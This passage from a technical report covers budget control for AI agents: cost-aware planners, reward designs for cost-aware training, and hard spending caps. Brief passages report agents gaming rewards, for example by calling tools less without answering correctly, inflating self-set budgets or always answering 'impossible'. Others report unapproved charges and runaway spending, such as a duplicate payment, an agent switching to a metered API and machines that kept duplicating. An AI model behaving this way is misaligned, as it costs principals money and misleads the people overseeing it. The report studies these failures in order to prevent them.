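2. The planner simulates the rest of the task as if every call succeeds. The agent picks each next call as usual, but a small language model trained on past tool use makes up the results, so the simulation incurs no tool fees.
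3. Another small model estimates the chance that each call will give the agent what it wants.
4. The planner divides each price by that chance, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by a caution factor.
5. If the answer is no more than the money left, and the agent can afford the proposed call, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the harness refuses and shows the agent the planned calls with their prices and chances, so that it can revise its plan.

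The division accounts for retries. If a call succeeds half the time and the agent repeats it until it works, it will need two attempts on average, so a $10 call has an expected cost of $20. Suppose the plan also includes a $20 call with a 0.8 chance of success:

$10 / 0.5 + $20 / 0.8 = $20 + $25 = $45

With $50 left, the plan passes at a caution factor of 1, because $45 is within the budget. A factor of 1.2 raises the figure to $54, so the plan fails.

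An expected cost is an average, so accepting the plan doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish it. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the agent has a 78% chance of completing both calls within the $50 budget.

The experiments used a lenient factor of 0.5. At that setting, the planner would accept the example with only $25 left, although the two calls cost $30 even if both work the first time. Only the check on the next call's price therefore strictly limits spending, while the forecast steers the agent towards plans it can probably finish. Raising the factor lowered both spending and the success rate, and the researchers found a good balance between 0.5 and 0.7.

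In the Google example, the agent under INTENT also began by proposing the 38-credit tool. The planner rejected it because, at an estimated 35% chance of success, its expected cost was about 109 credits. The agent then proposed a 7-credit substitute, which the planner rejected because it estimated the chance of success at 2%. The planner accepted a third tool at 9 credits. The agent went on to the income statement and the balance sheet, for a planned total of 43 credits.

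### What refusal achieves and what planning adds

Liu, Tian and colleagues compared INTENT with several other methods that block unaffordable calls. *DFSDT* searches through possible sequences of calls and abandons a branch when the next call would exceed the budget. *BTP* sets a quota for each tool in advance. *MCO*, a simpler method related to INTENT, simulates one possible future, including failures, and rejects the call if that future costs too much. The researchers also adapted BATS to a single budget in credits. The table shows token use relative to an agent with no cost information.

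| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: tasks solved | Tokens | GPT-5 nano: tasks solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 19.1% | 1.00 | 18.1% | 1.00 |
| Prices and running total | 30.9% | 0.56 | 48.5% | 0.76 |
| DFSDT | 44.9% | 1.14 | 57.2% | 1.08 |
| BTP | 46.4% | 0.84 | 57.7% | 0.87 |
| BATS | 53.0% | 4.13 | 52.8% | 5.76 |
| MCO | 58.9% | 2.15 | 71.4% | 2.28 |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 1.70 | 76.0% | 2.40 |

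DFSDT and all the methods below it stayed within budget in every run because software outside the model refused calls that would have exceeded it, which is how a hard cap works. The result therefore doesn't show whether the agents had good judgement about spending.

Refusal also raises the success rate, since an agent that can't overspend may still solve the task with the money it has. We can estimate this effect from the runs where agents had only prices and a running total. Among the runs that stayed within budget, GPT-4.1 mini solved 46% of its tasks and GPT-5 nano 55%. If a harness had blocked overspending in the other runs and they had done equally well, these would also have been the overall success rates. DFSDT and BTP scored close to these rates, so simple refusal seems to explain most of their gain over agents that had the same price information but could overspend.

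INTENT solved 17 to 19 percentage points more tasks than DFSDT and BTP, and little of this gain depended on looking ahead. GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of tasks with the full method and 60.2% when the researchers removed the simulation and checked only the next call, adjusted for its chance of success. It solved 59.3% when they kept the simulation but assumed that every call would succeed, and 62.7% when they replaced the trained estimate with each tool's past success rate. A harness that only looked up prices and past success rates might therefore provide much of the benefit, though the researchers did not test that combination.

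INTENT also had information that DFSDT lacked, because its helper models had learned from tens of thousands of recorded tool calls which tools tend to fail. INTENT already worked well with a few thousand records. A company could supply these from its own agents' logs, but a principal trying a new service would have none to train on.

On GPT-5 nano, BATS did worse than simple refusal and used more than five times as many tokens. BATS was designed for separate allowances for each tool, and the researchers had to adapt it, so the result may not show it at its best. Still, it suggests that a planning method designed for one kind of budget can fail with another.

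### Searching more narrowly as money runs out

Another approach is to let an agent explore several lines of inquiry and concentrate on the best one as its budget shrinks. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng et al., 2026) does this with a search tree in which each branch is a partial investigation. After every step, the model doing the research also acts as a critic and scores how much the step helped. It scores the change because models tend to be overconfident when they rate a whole investigation. The harness then prompts the agent to go deeper if the step helped, or to try something different if it didn't.

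The remaining budget determines how strongly the search favours the better branches. Let r be the share of the budget left, taking whichever of the tool-call and token budgets is closer to running out. A branch with value V gets the weight

V^(1/r)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For two branches valued at 0.6 and 0.3, the better branch's chance changes like this:

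| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

Early on, the agent gives the weaker branch a third of its effort in case the critic is wrong, but by the end it gives that branch almost none. If the agent has no answer when its tool calls run out or only a fifth of its tokens remain, the harness makes it answer from the most promising branch.

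Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. With 5 searches, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time. The comparison method, which ran independent attempts and took a majority vote, was right 19.4% of the time with 5 searches and 33.4% with 20. At the researchers' assumed prices, the maximum cost per question was 2.6 cents for 5 searches and 10.4 cents for 20.

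The tree by itself did not help. With 10 searches, choosing branches at random scored 21.5%, below the 26.8% for majority voting. Adding the critic brought the score to 30.9%, and adding the budget-dependent exponent brought it to 38.8%. (The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the search will almost certainly reach an answer if the budget is large enough. The proof concerns the critic's score passing a threshold, and a confident critic can still be wrong.)

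A later comparison had more mixed results. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested BATS, the tree search and the paper's own controller under the same very tight caps, from 1 tool call and 100 output tokens up to 3 calls and 500 tokens. The controller uses fixed rules to estimate the value of searching, breaking the question down or answering, relative to how much of the budget each would use, and then selects the model's next step. On Qwen3-32B, it beat the tree search in 15 of 16 combinations of benchmark and budget and beat BATS in 10. BATS often did well with the larger budgets, and the ranking was less consistent on a bigger Qwen model.

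Fang and colleagues do support one part of the tree-search result. When they removed the rule that makes further searching less attractive as the budget runs down, their controller's average score fell from about 0.52 to 0.38, the largest drop from removing any component. A larger budget can also lower the score. On one benchmark, the controller scored 0.60 with 2 calls and 300 tokens but 0.56 with 3 calls and 500 tokens, which the researchers attribute to redundant searching and noisier final answers.

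### Where the results may not carry over

The prices in these experiments are artificial. Li and colleagues charged the same for every search. In the INTENT test, prices were random, so a cheap tool was as likely to be good as an expensive one. Real sellers often charge more for better data, which makes cheap substitutes harder to find and mistakes about quality more costly.

INTENT also needs a price list. Its agents knew the exact fee for each call before making it, but a call that launches a cloud machine has no exact fee known in advance. To budget for the DN42 agent's machines, a planner would have needed to forecast how long they would run. A subscription is even harder to budget for, because the first payment may be a small part of what the principal ends up owing.

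Most of the models are old or small, so the overspending rates for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano shouldn't be read as rates for today's best agents. Newer models passed most of the budget tasks in Chen and colleagues' payment tests, but keeping to a budget is still a problem. In October, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) reported in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that two small Qwen3.5 models struggled to finish tasks within budget even when they were shown the total and remaining budget at every turn. *AllocBench* (2026) found that frontier models could divide up a budget as an abstract exercise but failed to apply the same reasoning when deciding whether to build a tool that would use more of the budget now and save some on later tasks.

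Planning also costs money. GPT-4.1 mini spent 24.9 credits per task on tools with INTENT, against 43.4 when it worked from prices and a running total, but INTENT tripled token use. The combined bill falls only if the tokens for a run without INTENT cost less than about 9 credits, roughly a fifth of that run's tool fees. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because small, cheap helper models used some of the extra tokens. A principal might also accept a higher bill for twice as many solved tasks.

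This kind of planning therefore suits jobs where tool fees make up most of the cost, such as when a cheap model buys expensive data. On Chen and colleagues' research questions, computation made up nearly all of Claude Fable 5.2's costs, so tripling computation to save a fraction of a cent on data would cost more than it saved. A running total of computation and data costs would add only a few tokens a turn.

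## Training agents to respect a budget

A harness that plans an agent's spending uses tokens to do so on every run. Training could instead make the model itself careful with money, so that it needs only a running total of what it has spent. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. What the model learns about spending depends on whether the score includes it.

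### What a success-only reward teaches

The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a model solves the same task once for $1 and once for $9, both attempts earn 1. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If they all succeed, the model has no difference in reward to learn from. If the $9 method succeeds even slightly more often, training favours it. An agent trained this way could learn to pay $6,500 for a 99% chance of finishing a task when $5 would give it a 95% chance.

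*OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of training search agents to search less. A model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), trained only on whether its answers were right, made 3.3 searches per question on a set of factual questions. A version trained to search less made about one search per question and was almost as accurate.

Success-only training does sometimes reduce spending as a by-product. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model learning to use image tools went from 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps, without an explicit penalty. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SelfBudgeter*, found something similar with reasoning. Rewarding only correct, properly formatted answers shortened responses to school maths problems from 2,865 tokens to 1,258, almost as short as with a reward that included a budget (1,232). On much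 harder competition problems, the same reward reduced the average only from 14,444 tokens to 11,095, while the budget reward brought it down to 4,288. (Some of the shortening came from an earlier round of training on examples.)

A reward based only on success can discourage spending that makes failure more likely, such as a search that returns misleading pages, but it does not discourage spending that only wastes money.

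### Three ways to include cost

Let S be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C the cost of the run in dollars, and B the budget. One option is to put a price on spending:

score = S − λC

Here λ is the fraction of a success that a dollar is worth. For a task worth $20 to the principal, λ is 1/20, or 0.05.

Another option is to set a limit on average spending and let training find the price:

score = S − μ(C − B)

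new μ = max(0, μ + η × (average C − B))

The multiplier μ starts low and rises whenever the average spending in a batch of runs exceeds the limit. If the runs average $14 against a limit of $10, and the step size η is 0.01, μ rises by 0.04. It falls when average spending is below the limit.

A developer can also give no reward to any run over budget:

score = S if C ≤ B, otherwise 0

Liu, Tian and colleagues use this formula to define the goal of INTENT. A harsher version gives −1 to every run over budget.

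Suppose the budget is $10. Run A succeeds but costs $12, while run B gives up after spending $2.

| Objective | Run A | Run B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 | 0 | A |
| Price of 0.05 per dollar | 0.40 | −0.10 | A |
| Spending limit, μ = 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.16 | A |
| Spending limit, μ = 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.60 | B |
| No reward over budget | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| −1 over budget | −1 | 0 | B |

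The right ranking depends on what the principal meant by $10. If it was a rough guess at the cost of a task worth $20, run A is clearly better. If the principal has only $10, the agent should not have carried out run A. The objectives also differ on successful runs within the budget, because a price on spending favours a $2 success over a $9 success, while the cutoff scores them equally.

Lamb and colleagues point out that when runs have different budgets, the limit on average spending lets an agent overspend on tight budgets and make up for it by underspending on generous ones. Their version keeps a separate multiplier for each budget and raises it according to how often runs exceed that budget.

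### Training for fewer tool calls

Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of tool calls, m. In one version, the reward is

S × cos(mπ / (2m + c))

where c is the maximum number of calls, set to 4 for search. A correct answer earns 1 without a search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. A wrong answer earns nothing. The researchers also tried adding the efficiency reward instead of multiplying by it, and the model learned to collect it by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

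A second version, for GRPO, compares the number of calls in each correct attempt with the fewest that any correct attempt at the same question has needed. If the fewest is one search, a correct attempt with three earns 0.71. The table gives results for GRPO and PPO, another training algorithm, on Natural Questions (NQ) and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts.

| Model and training | NQ: correct | Calls | HotpotQA: correct | Calls |
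|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, success only (PPO) | 40.3% | 1.74 | 27.9% | 1.72 |
| 3B, OTC (PPO) | 35.5% | 1.01 | 26.0% | 1.03 |
| 3B, OTC (GRPO) | 44.4% | 1.01 | 36.5% | 1.39 |
| 7B, success only (PPO) | 44.9% | 3.28 | 38.0% | 3.74 |
| 7B, OTC (PPO) | 44.6% | 1.04 | 38.3% | 1.46 |
| 7B, OTC (GRPO) | 44.4% | 0.99 | 36.6% | 1.01 |

The PPO rows are the fairest comparison, because the GRPO rows change the algorithm as well as the reward. On the larger model, the number of searches fell by more than 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. On the smaller model, accuracy on NQ fell by 4.8 points. The reduction of up to 73.1% in the original abstract comes from a GRPO row. A later version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, gives 68.3%, which matches the PPO comparison. The researchers also changed the prompt slightly to tell the model to search only when necessary,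 so the reward may not account for the whole reduction.

Accuracy fell more on some other tasks. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, the 7B model trained with GRPO made 0.78 searches per question instead of 3.64, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. A small maths model with a tool for running code made 0.6 calls per problem instead of two on a 2024 competition, and its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. The competition had 30 problems, so the model got two fewer right, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

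*AdaTIR* (2026) also found that OTC reduced accuracy on a small model. It reports that adjusting the penalty to each problem's difficulty cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points on the same competition. But in *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims, adding OTC's efficiency term reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, halved response length and raised accuracy by four to five points. *ToolSciVer* tested both versions with a prompt that encouraged tool use, which may have made the version without the term look especially wasteful.

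Training can penalise only excess calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards a model for including the calls in a reference solution. Because that reward alone would encourage as many calls as possible, it also penalises calls beyond the number in the reference solution, with some slack. On tasks that need no tool, the model gets the full reward only if it makes no calls. This method avoids penalising necessary work, but it requires a reference solution for every training task.

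### Training models to follow a stated budget

SelfBudgeter trains a model to write down a token budget before solving a problem. The user can also set the budget. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the budget is no larger than the length of the original model's correct answer, and whether the response's length is close to the budget.

The 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote responses that were 61% shorter on average across three sets of maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1% on the easiest set and from 74.9% to 78.5% on the middle one, but fell from 22.2% to 21.1% on the hardest.

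The model was less precise about keeping to its budget. In the best-behaved variant, about 96% of responses came within 50% of the budget the model had set itself, but only 65% came within 20%. That variant was also less accurate than one that kept to its budgets less closely. When users supplied budgets between 50 and 2,000 tokens, larger budgets produced longer responses, but the response lengths did not match the budgets, so a user would have to convert one into the other. The training also reduces the reward for responses that are much too short, which makes the budget a target, so a principal who needs a ceiling still needs software to enforce it.

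SelfBudgeter controls the length of one response, but an agent has to spread a budget over many turns. Lamb and colleagues trained small Qwen3.5 models to do this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests by writing programs over several turns. The researchers told the agents their total and remaining budget at every turn and varied the budget from run to run. They compared eleven objectives and trained a separate model for each kind of budget (tokens, API calls or steps).

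The best penalties for overspending clearly beat training on success alone, although the success-only agents saw the same budget information. No objective was best at everything:

- A smooth penalty that grows with the size of the overspend most often achieved the highest rate of success within a given budget.
- A fixed reward of −1 for overspending generally gave the highest rate of staying within budget when nothing enforced it.
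- A penalty that combined the frequency and size of overspending came closest, on average, to the best result at each budget.

The smooth penalty likely helps the model learn even when every attempt overspends, whereas a cutoff scores a run that is 5% over budget the same as one that is 300% over.

The trained agents also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training. With step budgets, the improvement carried over to harder tasks and to a different benchmark. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report similar flexibility for search agents, even with budgets outside the training range. They first train the agent with detailed prompts about how to use a shrinking budget, then have it practise without them. Their reward puts more weight on efficiency for questions the agent usually gets right than for those it usually gets wrong. That should make the agent less likely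 to give up on hard questions to save a few searches.

### Training models to forecast their costs

Lin and colleagues trained models to predict their token use, which is a different skill from reducing it. They started with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 794 partial runs of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, each labeled with either a range for the remaining tokens or "impossible".

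On a balanced test, the model's accuracy at telling feasible runs from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and needed to learn the format. The initial 25.5% supports this, since random guessing would score 50%.

Forecasting a range was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues raised this to 47% with supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28%. Models trained to give much wider ranges exceeded 90%, above the 47% ceiling given in the abstract, but their forecasts were too vague to use. The success rate after training also varied by task. It was 79% for costs in the warehouse simulation, 57% on search questions, and zero on software repairs, where barely half the answers were in a valid format.

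Without the examples, reinforcement learning produced a model that answered "impossible" every time, because that earned more reward than the untrained model's attempts. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, and a correct range earned up to 1.8 depending on how narrow it was. The untrained model rarely produced a good range and averaged 0.02, while always answering "impossible" was right half the time and averaged 0.10. Starting with the examples gave the model ranges good enough to earn more than 0.10 on average.

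The training also transferred poorly. Models tested on a task they had not trained on kept 17% to 36% of their reward. In two of the three such tests, none of their ranges contained the true figure, so all the remaining reward came from correctly answering "impossible". A developer would probably need training examples from each kind of work.

Training a small classifier to allocate tool calls may be easier than retraining the agent. Wu and colleagues used classifiers to assign a fixed number of calls to the questions where the model seemed to need help most. This improved average results for all six open models they tested. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they ranked all the questions in advance, while the models' own calls counted in order until the allowance ran out.

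### Side effects of penalising cost

An agent trained to save money may give up too early. Suppose its reward is 1 for success, minus 0.05 for each dollar it spends. If finishing a task would take another $6 and has a 25% chance of success, the agent expects to gain 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 by continuing, so it should stop. That is the right decision for a task worth $20. But if the agent was trained with this penalty on $20 tasks and then gets one worth $200, it gives up an expected $50 to save $6.

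Developers can reduce this risk by never rewarding a failure more than a success. SelfBudgeter's lowest reward for a correct answer is 0.1, and its highest for a wrong answer is zero. Lamb and colleagues cap one of their penalties for the same reason. The −1 cutoff lacks this protection, so an agent that is unlikely to finish in time scores better by stopping.

Another danger is that the agent skips checks. Li, Dong and colleagues compared the original model's school maths answers with SelfBudgeter's much shorter ones. SelfBudgeter correctly answered 173 questions that the original had got wrong, but missed 20 that the original had got right. One of those 20 was about snails and fish in two aquariums. SelfBudgeter dropped a factor of two, checked its answer with the same faulty equation, and reported 14 fish per tank instead of seven. The original had reread the question several times, which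 seemed wasteful but led to the right answer.

In this experiment, the savings came mostly from cutting filler such as "Let me check", and accuracy improved overall. Cutting checks is riskier for a coding agent, because its checks are test runs, which cost money but can catch bugs. If the training score falls when the agent misses a bug that a skipped test would have caught, the agent learns which tests are worth running. Otherwise, skipping tests always raises the agent's score.

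An agent can also shift its spending to something the reward doesn't count. If a model avoids a search that costs a tenth of a cent by writing 5,000 more tokens of reasoning, those tokens cost 20 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. Training that penalises only tool calls would reward this exchange. The experiments on tool calls show little sign of it, since responses became shorter in both OTC and *ToolSciVer*. But Lamb and colleagues' training also creates this incentive, because each step counts as one unit whether the agent writes ten tokens or ten thousand. In the Codex case, a reward that counted only subscription quota would have favoured the switch to the metered API. The obvious remedy is to count every cost in dollars. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) looks beyond the number of calls and trains a model to coordinate other models and tools while balancing correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences.

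A model that sets its own budget can inflate it. When SelfBudgeter allowed a loose match between the budget and the response's length, the model began stating larger budgets late in training, because a correct response received the highest reward when its length was at the low end of the permitted range. Keeping the tolerance tight throughout training stopped this but cut accuracy on the hardest problems to 10.0%. Starting with a loose tolerance and steadily tightening it gave the best results.

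### Prices that change after training

A penalty built into training can become outdated. If an agent learned to avoid searches when they were expensive, it may keep avoiding them when they become free.

Liu, Tian and colleagues use this problem to argue for planning at run time. During training, they say, a model can only link its experience of a tool to the tool's written description. The tool's price, reliability or coverage may later change while the description stays the same, and new tools may appear. Frequent retraining would be expensive for a large model, and practising on real tools would add their fees. There are also so many possible tool calls that learning by trial and error would take a lot of practice.

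The reply is that a model can learn how to use prices instead of memorising them. Lamb and colleagues' agents read their budget from the conversation, so a new budget requires no retraining. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, supply the costs as well. In one of their tasks, an agent can answer a question directly or search first, and a search multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount γ. It should search if

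γ × (chance of being right after searching) ≥ (chance of being right now)

Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its answer and would have a 90% chance of being right after searching. With γ at 0.8, searching is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is more than 0.6, so the agent should search. If searching becomes more expensive and γ falls to 0.6, searching is worth only 0.54, and the agent should answer at once. The agent can make this change without retraining if it has the new value of γ and a reliable estimate of its own chances.

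That estimate is the difficult part. On a set of questions about obscure facts, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A simple statistical correction, fitted on separate questions, reduced the gap to about 3 points. Ding and colleagues put the corrected confidence in the prompt. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model accurate confidence, because a model that trains for long on a set of questions is more likely to memorise facts than to correct its confidence.

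In a second task, the agent had to work with data files whose format it didn't know. The agent could test its assumptions about the format or run its code without testing them, and these options had different costs. A small separate model used the filename to estimate the probability of each format and gave the agent these estimates. Agents trained with this information did better than agents trained in the usual way, which did not learn to adjust their behaviour to the situation.

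The reply works well for prices, which a harness can look up, but less well for a tool that has become unreliable without notice, because somebody has to keep the estimates of success up to date. INTENT's helper models have the same weakness, though retraining a small helper costs far less than retraining the agent. None of these experiments trained an agent on a changing list of dollar prices. Lamb and colleagues set budgets in tokens, calls or steps, and Ding and colleagues represent costs as discounts on a reward.

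### Being frugal, obeying a limit and asking first

Penalizing all spending teaches an agent to spend less even when money is left, while a cutoff teaches it to stay within a limit, though it may still use the whole budget. Developers of leading models already use something like the cutoff approach. According to Lamb and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers trained a separate expert for each level of effort, using a reward that drops sharply at a limit, and then combined the experts into one model. Lamb and colleagues also report that other frontier models are trained with penalties proportional to the amount over the limit.

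Neither kind of reward trains an agent to ask before incurring a new kind of charge. C is an amount of money, so a $5 search fee and the first $5 of a monthly subscription count the same. An agent could spend little and stay within budget while paying for something its principal never agreed to, much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid sellers twice in Chen and colleagues' tests.

To teach an agent to ask before spending, a developer would need training tasks that include charges the principal has not approved, and a way for the agent to ask the principal about them. The score would have to penalise any unapproved charge, even a small one in a task that succeeded. It would also need a small penalty for each question, or the agent would learn to ask about every charge, however small.

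## Spending caps and where to enforce them

Even a well-trained agent can misjudge a price or pay for something its principal never approved, so software that the agent can't override should enforce the final spending limit. A *hard cap* blocks spending beyond a set limit, while a *soft cap* only sends a warning when the limit is reached. The protection a hard cap gives the principal depends on which charges it covers and how quickly it takes effect.

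### Five places to put a cap

| Location | Spending it covers | Spending it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The run's model calls and tool calls | Calls by programs the agent starts; machines that outlive the run |
| Gateway (a server that relays calls for many agents) | Every call that goes through it | Calls made directly with another credential |
| API key or project | All use of that key or project, whichever program makes the calls | Other vendors |
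| Cloud account | Machines, storage and other services in the account | Other vendors; charges not yet in the billing data |
| Payment card | Every vendor that charges the card | Debts that have not yet reached the card |

In the Codex case, neither a harness nor a gateway would have counted the $453, because separate programs contacted the providers directly. A hard cap on the OpenAI project would have stopped the OpenAI calls but not the ones to Gemini.

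A gateway therefore works only if the agent has no other way to pay. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells such a gateway, describes routing tools through the gateway and removing the agent's direct credentials as "the same piece of work".

The harness and the gateway can both refuse a call before it costs anything. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends placing such checks outside the agent's loop so that a manipulated prompt can't bypass them. It suggests separate limits for each cycle of the loop, each task and each day. The per-cycle limit catches a single runaway loop, and the daily limit catches high use spread over many ordinary-looking tasks. A gateway can also add up one person's use across several agents. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes per-user limits covering every tool, model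 and agent behind the gateway.

A card limit is weak protection against metered bills, because the principal still owes for services already used if the payment is declined. It works better with prepaid credit, where the calls stop if a top-up is declined and the balance runs out.

Caps at different vendors also add up, so an agent with a $100 cap at each of three vendors can spend $300. In *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, Baker (2026) counts five spending controls that large AI and cloud companies released between June and August 2026. Each covers only what its own vendor bills. At least two, both from OpenAI, reworked or restored earlier limits.

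### How far spending runs past a limit

A cap that relies on billing data can't react to a charge until the charge appears there. The delay is the *billing lag*, and the amount spent beyond the limit before spending stops is the *overshoot*:

overshoot = spending rate × (lag + time to act)

The time to act might be the hours before somebody reads an email, or the seconds that software needs to change a permission.

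The DN42 agent spent $6,531.30 in about 24 hours, or about $272 an hour. AWS Budgets updates up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart. At the DN42 agent's rate, an eight-hour delay would allow about $2,180 of spending beyond the limit, and a twelve-hour delay about $3,270. Agents that spend faster need caps that respond much sooner. With even a five-minute delay, the ledger agent that reportedly spent $50,000 in under an hour would have exceeded its limit by more than $4,000.

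A principal can allow for overshoot by setting the limit lower. With an eight-hour delay at the DN42 rate, the overshoot is $2,180, so a principal who can afford to lose at most $3,000 should set the limit at $3,000 − $2,180 = $820. If the principal can afford to lose only $2,000, no limit is low enough, because the overshoot alone exceeds that amount, and the principal has to shorten the delay or slow the spending.

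The average rate may also be too low a figure to plan with. The DN42 agent kept duplicating its machines, so it was probably spending faster at the end of the day than at the start. It is safer to use the highest rate the agent could reach, and a principal can set that rate in advance. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, customers can limit the input and output tokens that a *workspace*, a subdivision of their account, uses each minute. With a limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute, output from Claude Fable 5.2 can't cost more than $4 a minute, so a ten-minute delay adds at most $40 for output. (Input needs its own limit.)

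### Reserving money before each call

Up-to-date spending data still isn't enough to enforce a cap when several agents share a budget. Suppose $5 is left and ten agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $5 and makes a call that costs $4. Together they spend $40, which is $35 more than was left.

A *reservation* prevents this by setting aside the highest possible cost of a call before the call starts:

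1. The harness or gateway works out the most the call could cost, using the full price of the input, the maximum length of the output and any tool fees.
2. It subtracts past spending and existing reservations from the limit to find the available balance.
3. If the available balance covers the maximum cost, it reserves that amount. Otherwise, it refuses the call or makes it wait.
4. After the call, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost and returns the difference.
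5. If a call times out, it keeps the reservation until the provider's records settle the cost.

Steps 2 and 3 have to happen as one indivisible operation, or two workers could still claim the same money. With reservations, the first worker sets aside $4, leaving $1, and the other nine have to wait. If the first call costs only $1.50, the available balance rises to $3.50, which is still too little for another $4 reservation. Spending and reservations together never exceed the limit, provided no call costs more than the maximum reserved for it.

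The guarantee slows the work down because each call has to reserve its maximum cost, which can be far above the usual cost. A call to Fable 5.2 with 200,000 tokens of conversation and an output limit of 32,000 tokens costs $2.00 + $1.28 = $3.28 if the harness has to write the whole conversation to the cache and the model uses its full output limit. The same call costs about 6 cents if the conversation is already in the cache and the model writes 500 tokens. With $5 left, only one worker could run at a time, though ten typical calls would cost about 60 cents. Lowering the output limit to 2,000 tokens cuts the reservation to $2.08, so two workers could run at once.

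Machines rented by the hour need a shutdown time before the harness can reserve money for them, because without one they have no maximum cost. A $2-an-hour machine that shuts down after six hours needs a reservation of $12, plus storage.

Some hard caps work without reservations. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that companies can run between their developers and the model. The gateway compares a developer's past spending with the cap before each request, and adds the request's cost after the response. Parallel requests could therefore all pass the check before any of their costs are counted. If a developer has $1 left and 100 sub-agents each send a 50-cent request at once, the developer could spend $50. Anthropic calls the mechanism a circuit breaker and says the amounts are estimates.

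### Sharing a budget with sub-agents

The same method works when an agent hands part of its job to sub-agents. Suppose a parent agent has $20 and starts three sub-agents with $5 each. The harness reserves $15 of the parent's budget, leaving $5 for the parent. Each sub-agent's calls, and any further agents it starts, draw on its own $5. If one sub-agent finishes after spending $2, the other $3 goes back to the parent, which then has $8 available. The whole job can't cost more than $20, however many agents there are.

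Fixed shares can leave one sub-agent with unused money while another runs short. A shared pool avoids that but lets one runaway sub-agent spend everything. One compromise is a shared pool with a cap for each sub-agent. Opper, a service that gives companies access to many AI models, arranges its customers' budgets this way. Each project's spending counts toward the organisation's budget, and no project's cap can be higher than the organisation's.

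A spending cap on a group may apply to each member separately rather than to the group's total, as it does in Anthropic's gateway. The documentation gives the example of a $100 daily cap on a group called "contractors". With 50 contractors, the group could spend $5,000 a day.

The harness should keep these accounts itself. If the parent agent did the bookkeeping, it could give three sub-agents $10 each out of $20.

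### What the providers' own limits do

The main providers now offer hard caps, but they differ in how quickly they act and what they stop. The table draws on AWS's account documentation, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, OpenAI's *Spend limits*, the Anthropic pages and Microsoft's *Change the Azure spending limit* (archived).

| Control | What happens at the limit | Speed | Who can use it |
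|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | An alert, plus an optional action | Data updated up to three times a day | AWS customers |
| AWS project spend limits | Stops all the project's resources | No figure given | Some customers on paid plans |
| Google Cloud spend caps | Blocks new requests to one service in one project | Minutes for AI services | Direct customers, for four services |
| OpenAI hard limits | Refuses API requests | Short delay, slight overshoot | API customers who turn them on |
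| Anthropic API limits | Refuses requests | No figure given | API organisations and workspaces |
| Anthropic apps gateway | Refuses requests | Checks before every request | Companies that run the gateway |
| Azure spending limit | Stops virtual machines and other services | When the credit runs out | Subscriptions with included credit |

**AWS Budgets** can do more than send alerts. A customer can attach an action that denies permission to create resources, and AWS also offers actions on running machines, either automatic or after a person approves them. But these actions depend on the same delayed data as the alerts. Kelly points out that the public record doesn't show whether the DN42 operator had set up any AWS budget, so that case isn't evidence that Budgets failed.

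AWS announced project spend limits on 16 September 2026. They go further than Budgets by pausing everything in the project, but they are in limited release. The lowest limit is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher, and a customer can set limits on up to ten projects. AWS doesn't say how soon after the spending the pause takes effect. It classes the limits as a type of AWS Budget, so they might depend on the same slow data. The DN42 agent would have passed a $20 limit in under five minutes, but if the pause had taken eight hours, the bill would still have been about $2,200.

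AWS offers optional early controls on these projects. They stop new launches about seven days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit, and pause the most expensive resources about four days before. Because these controls rely on forecasts, they suit spending that grows over weeks and would be little help with a sudden burst.

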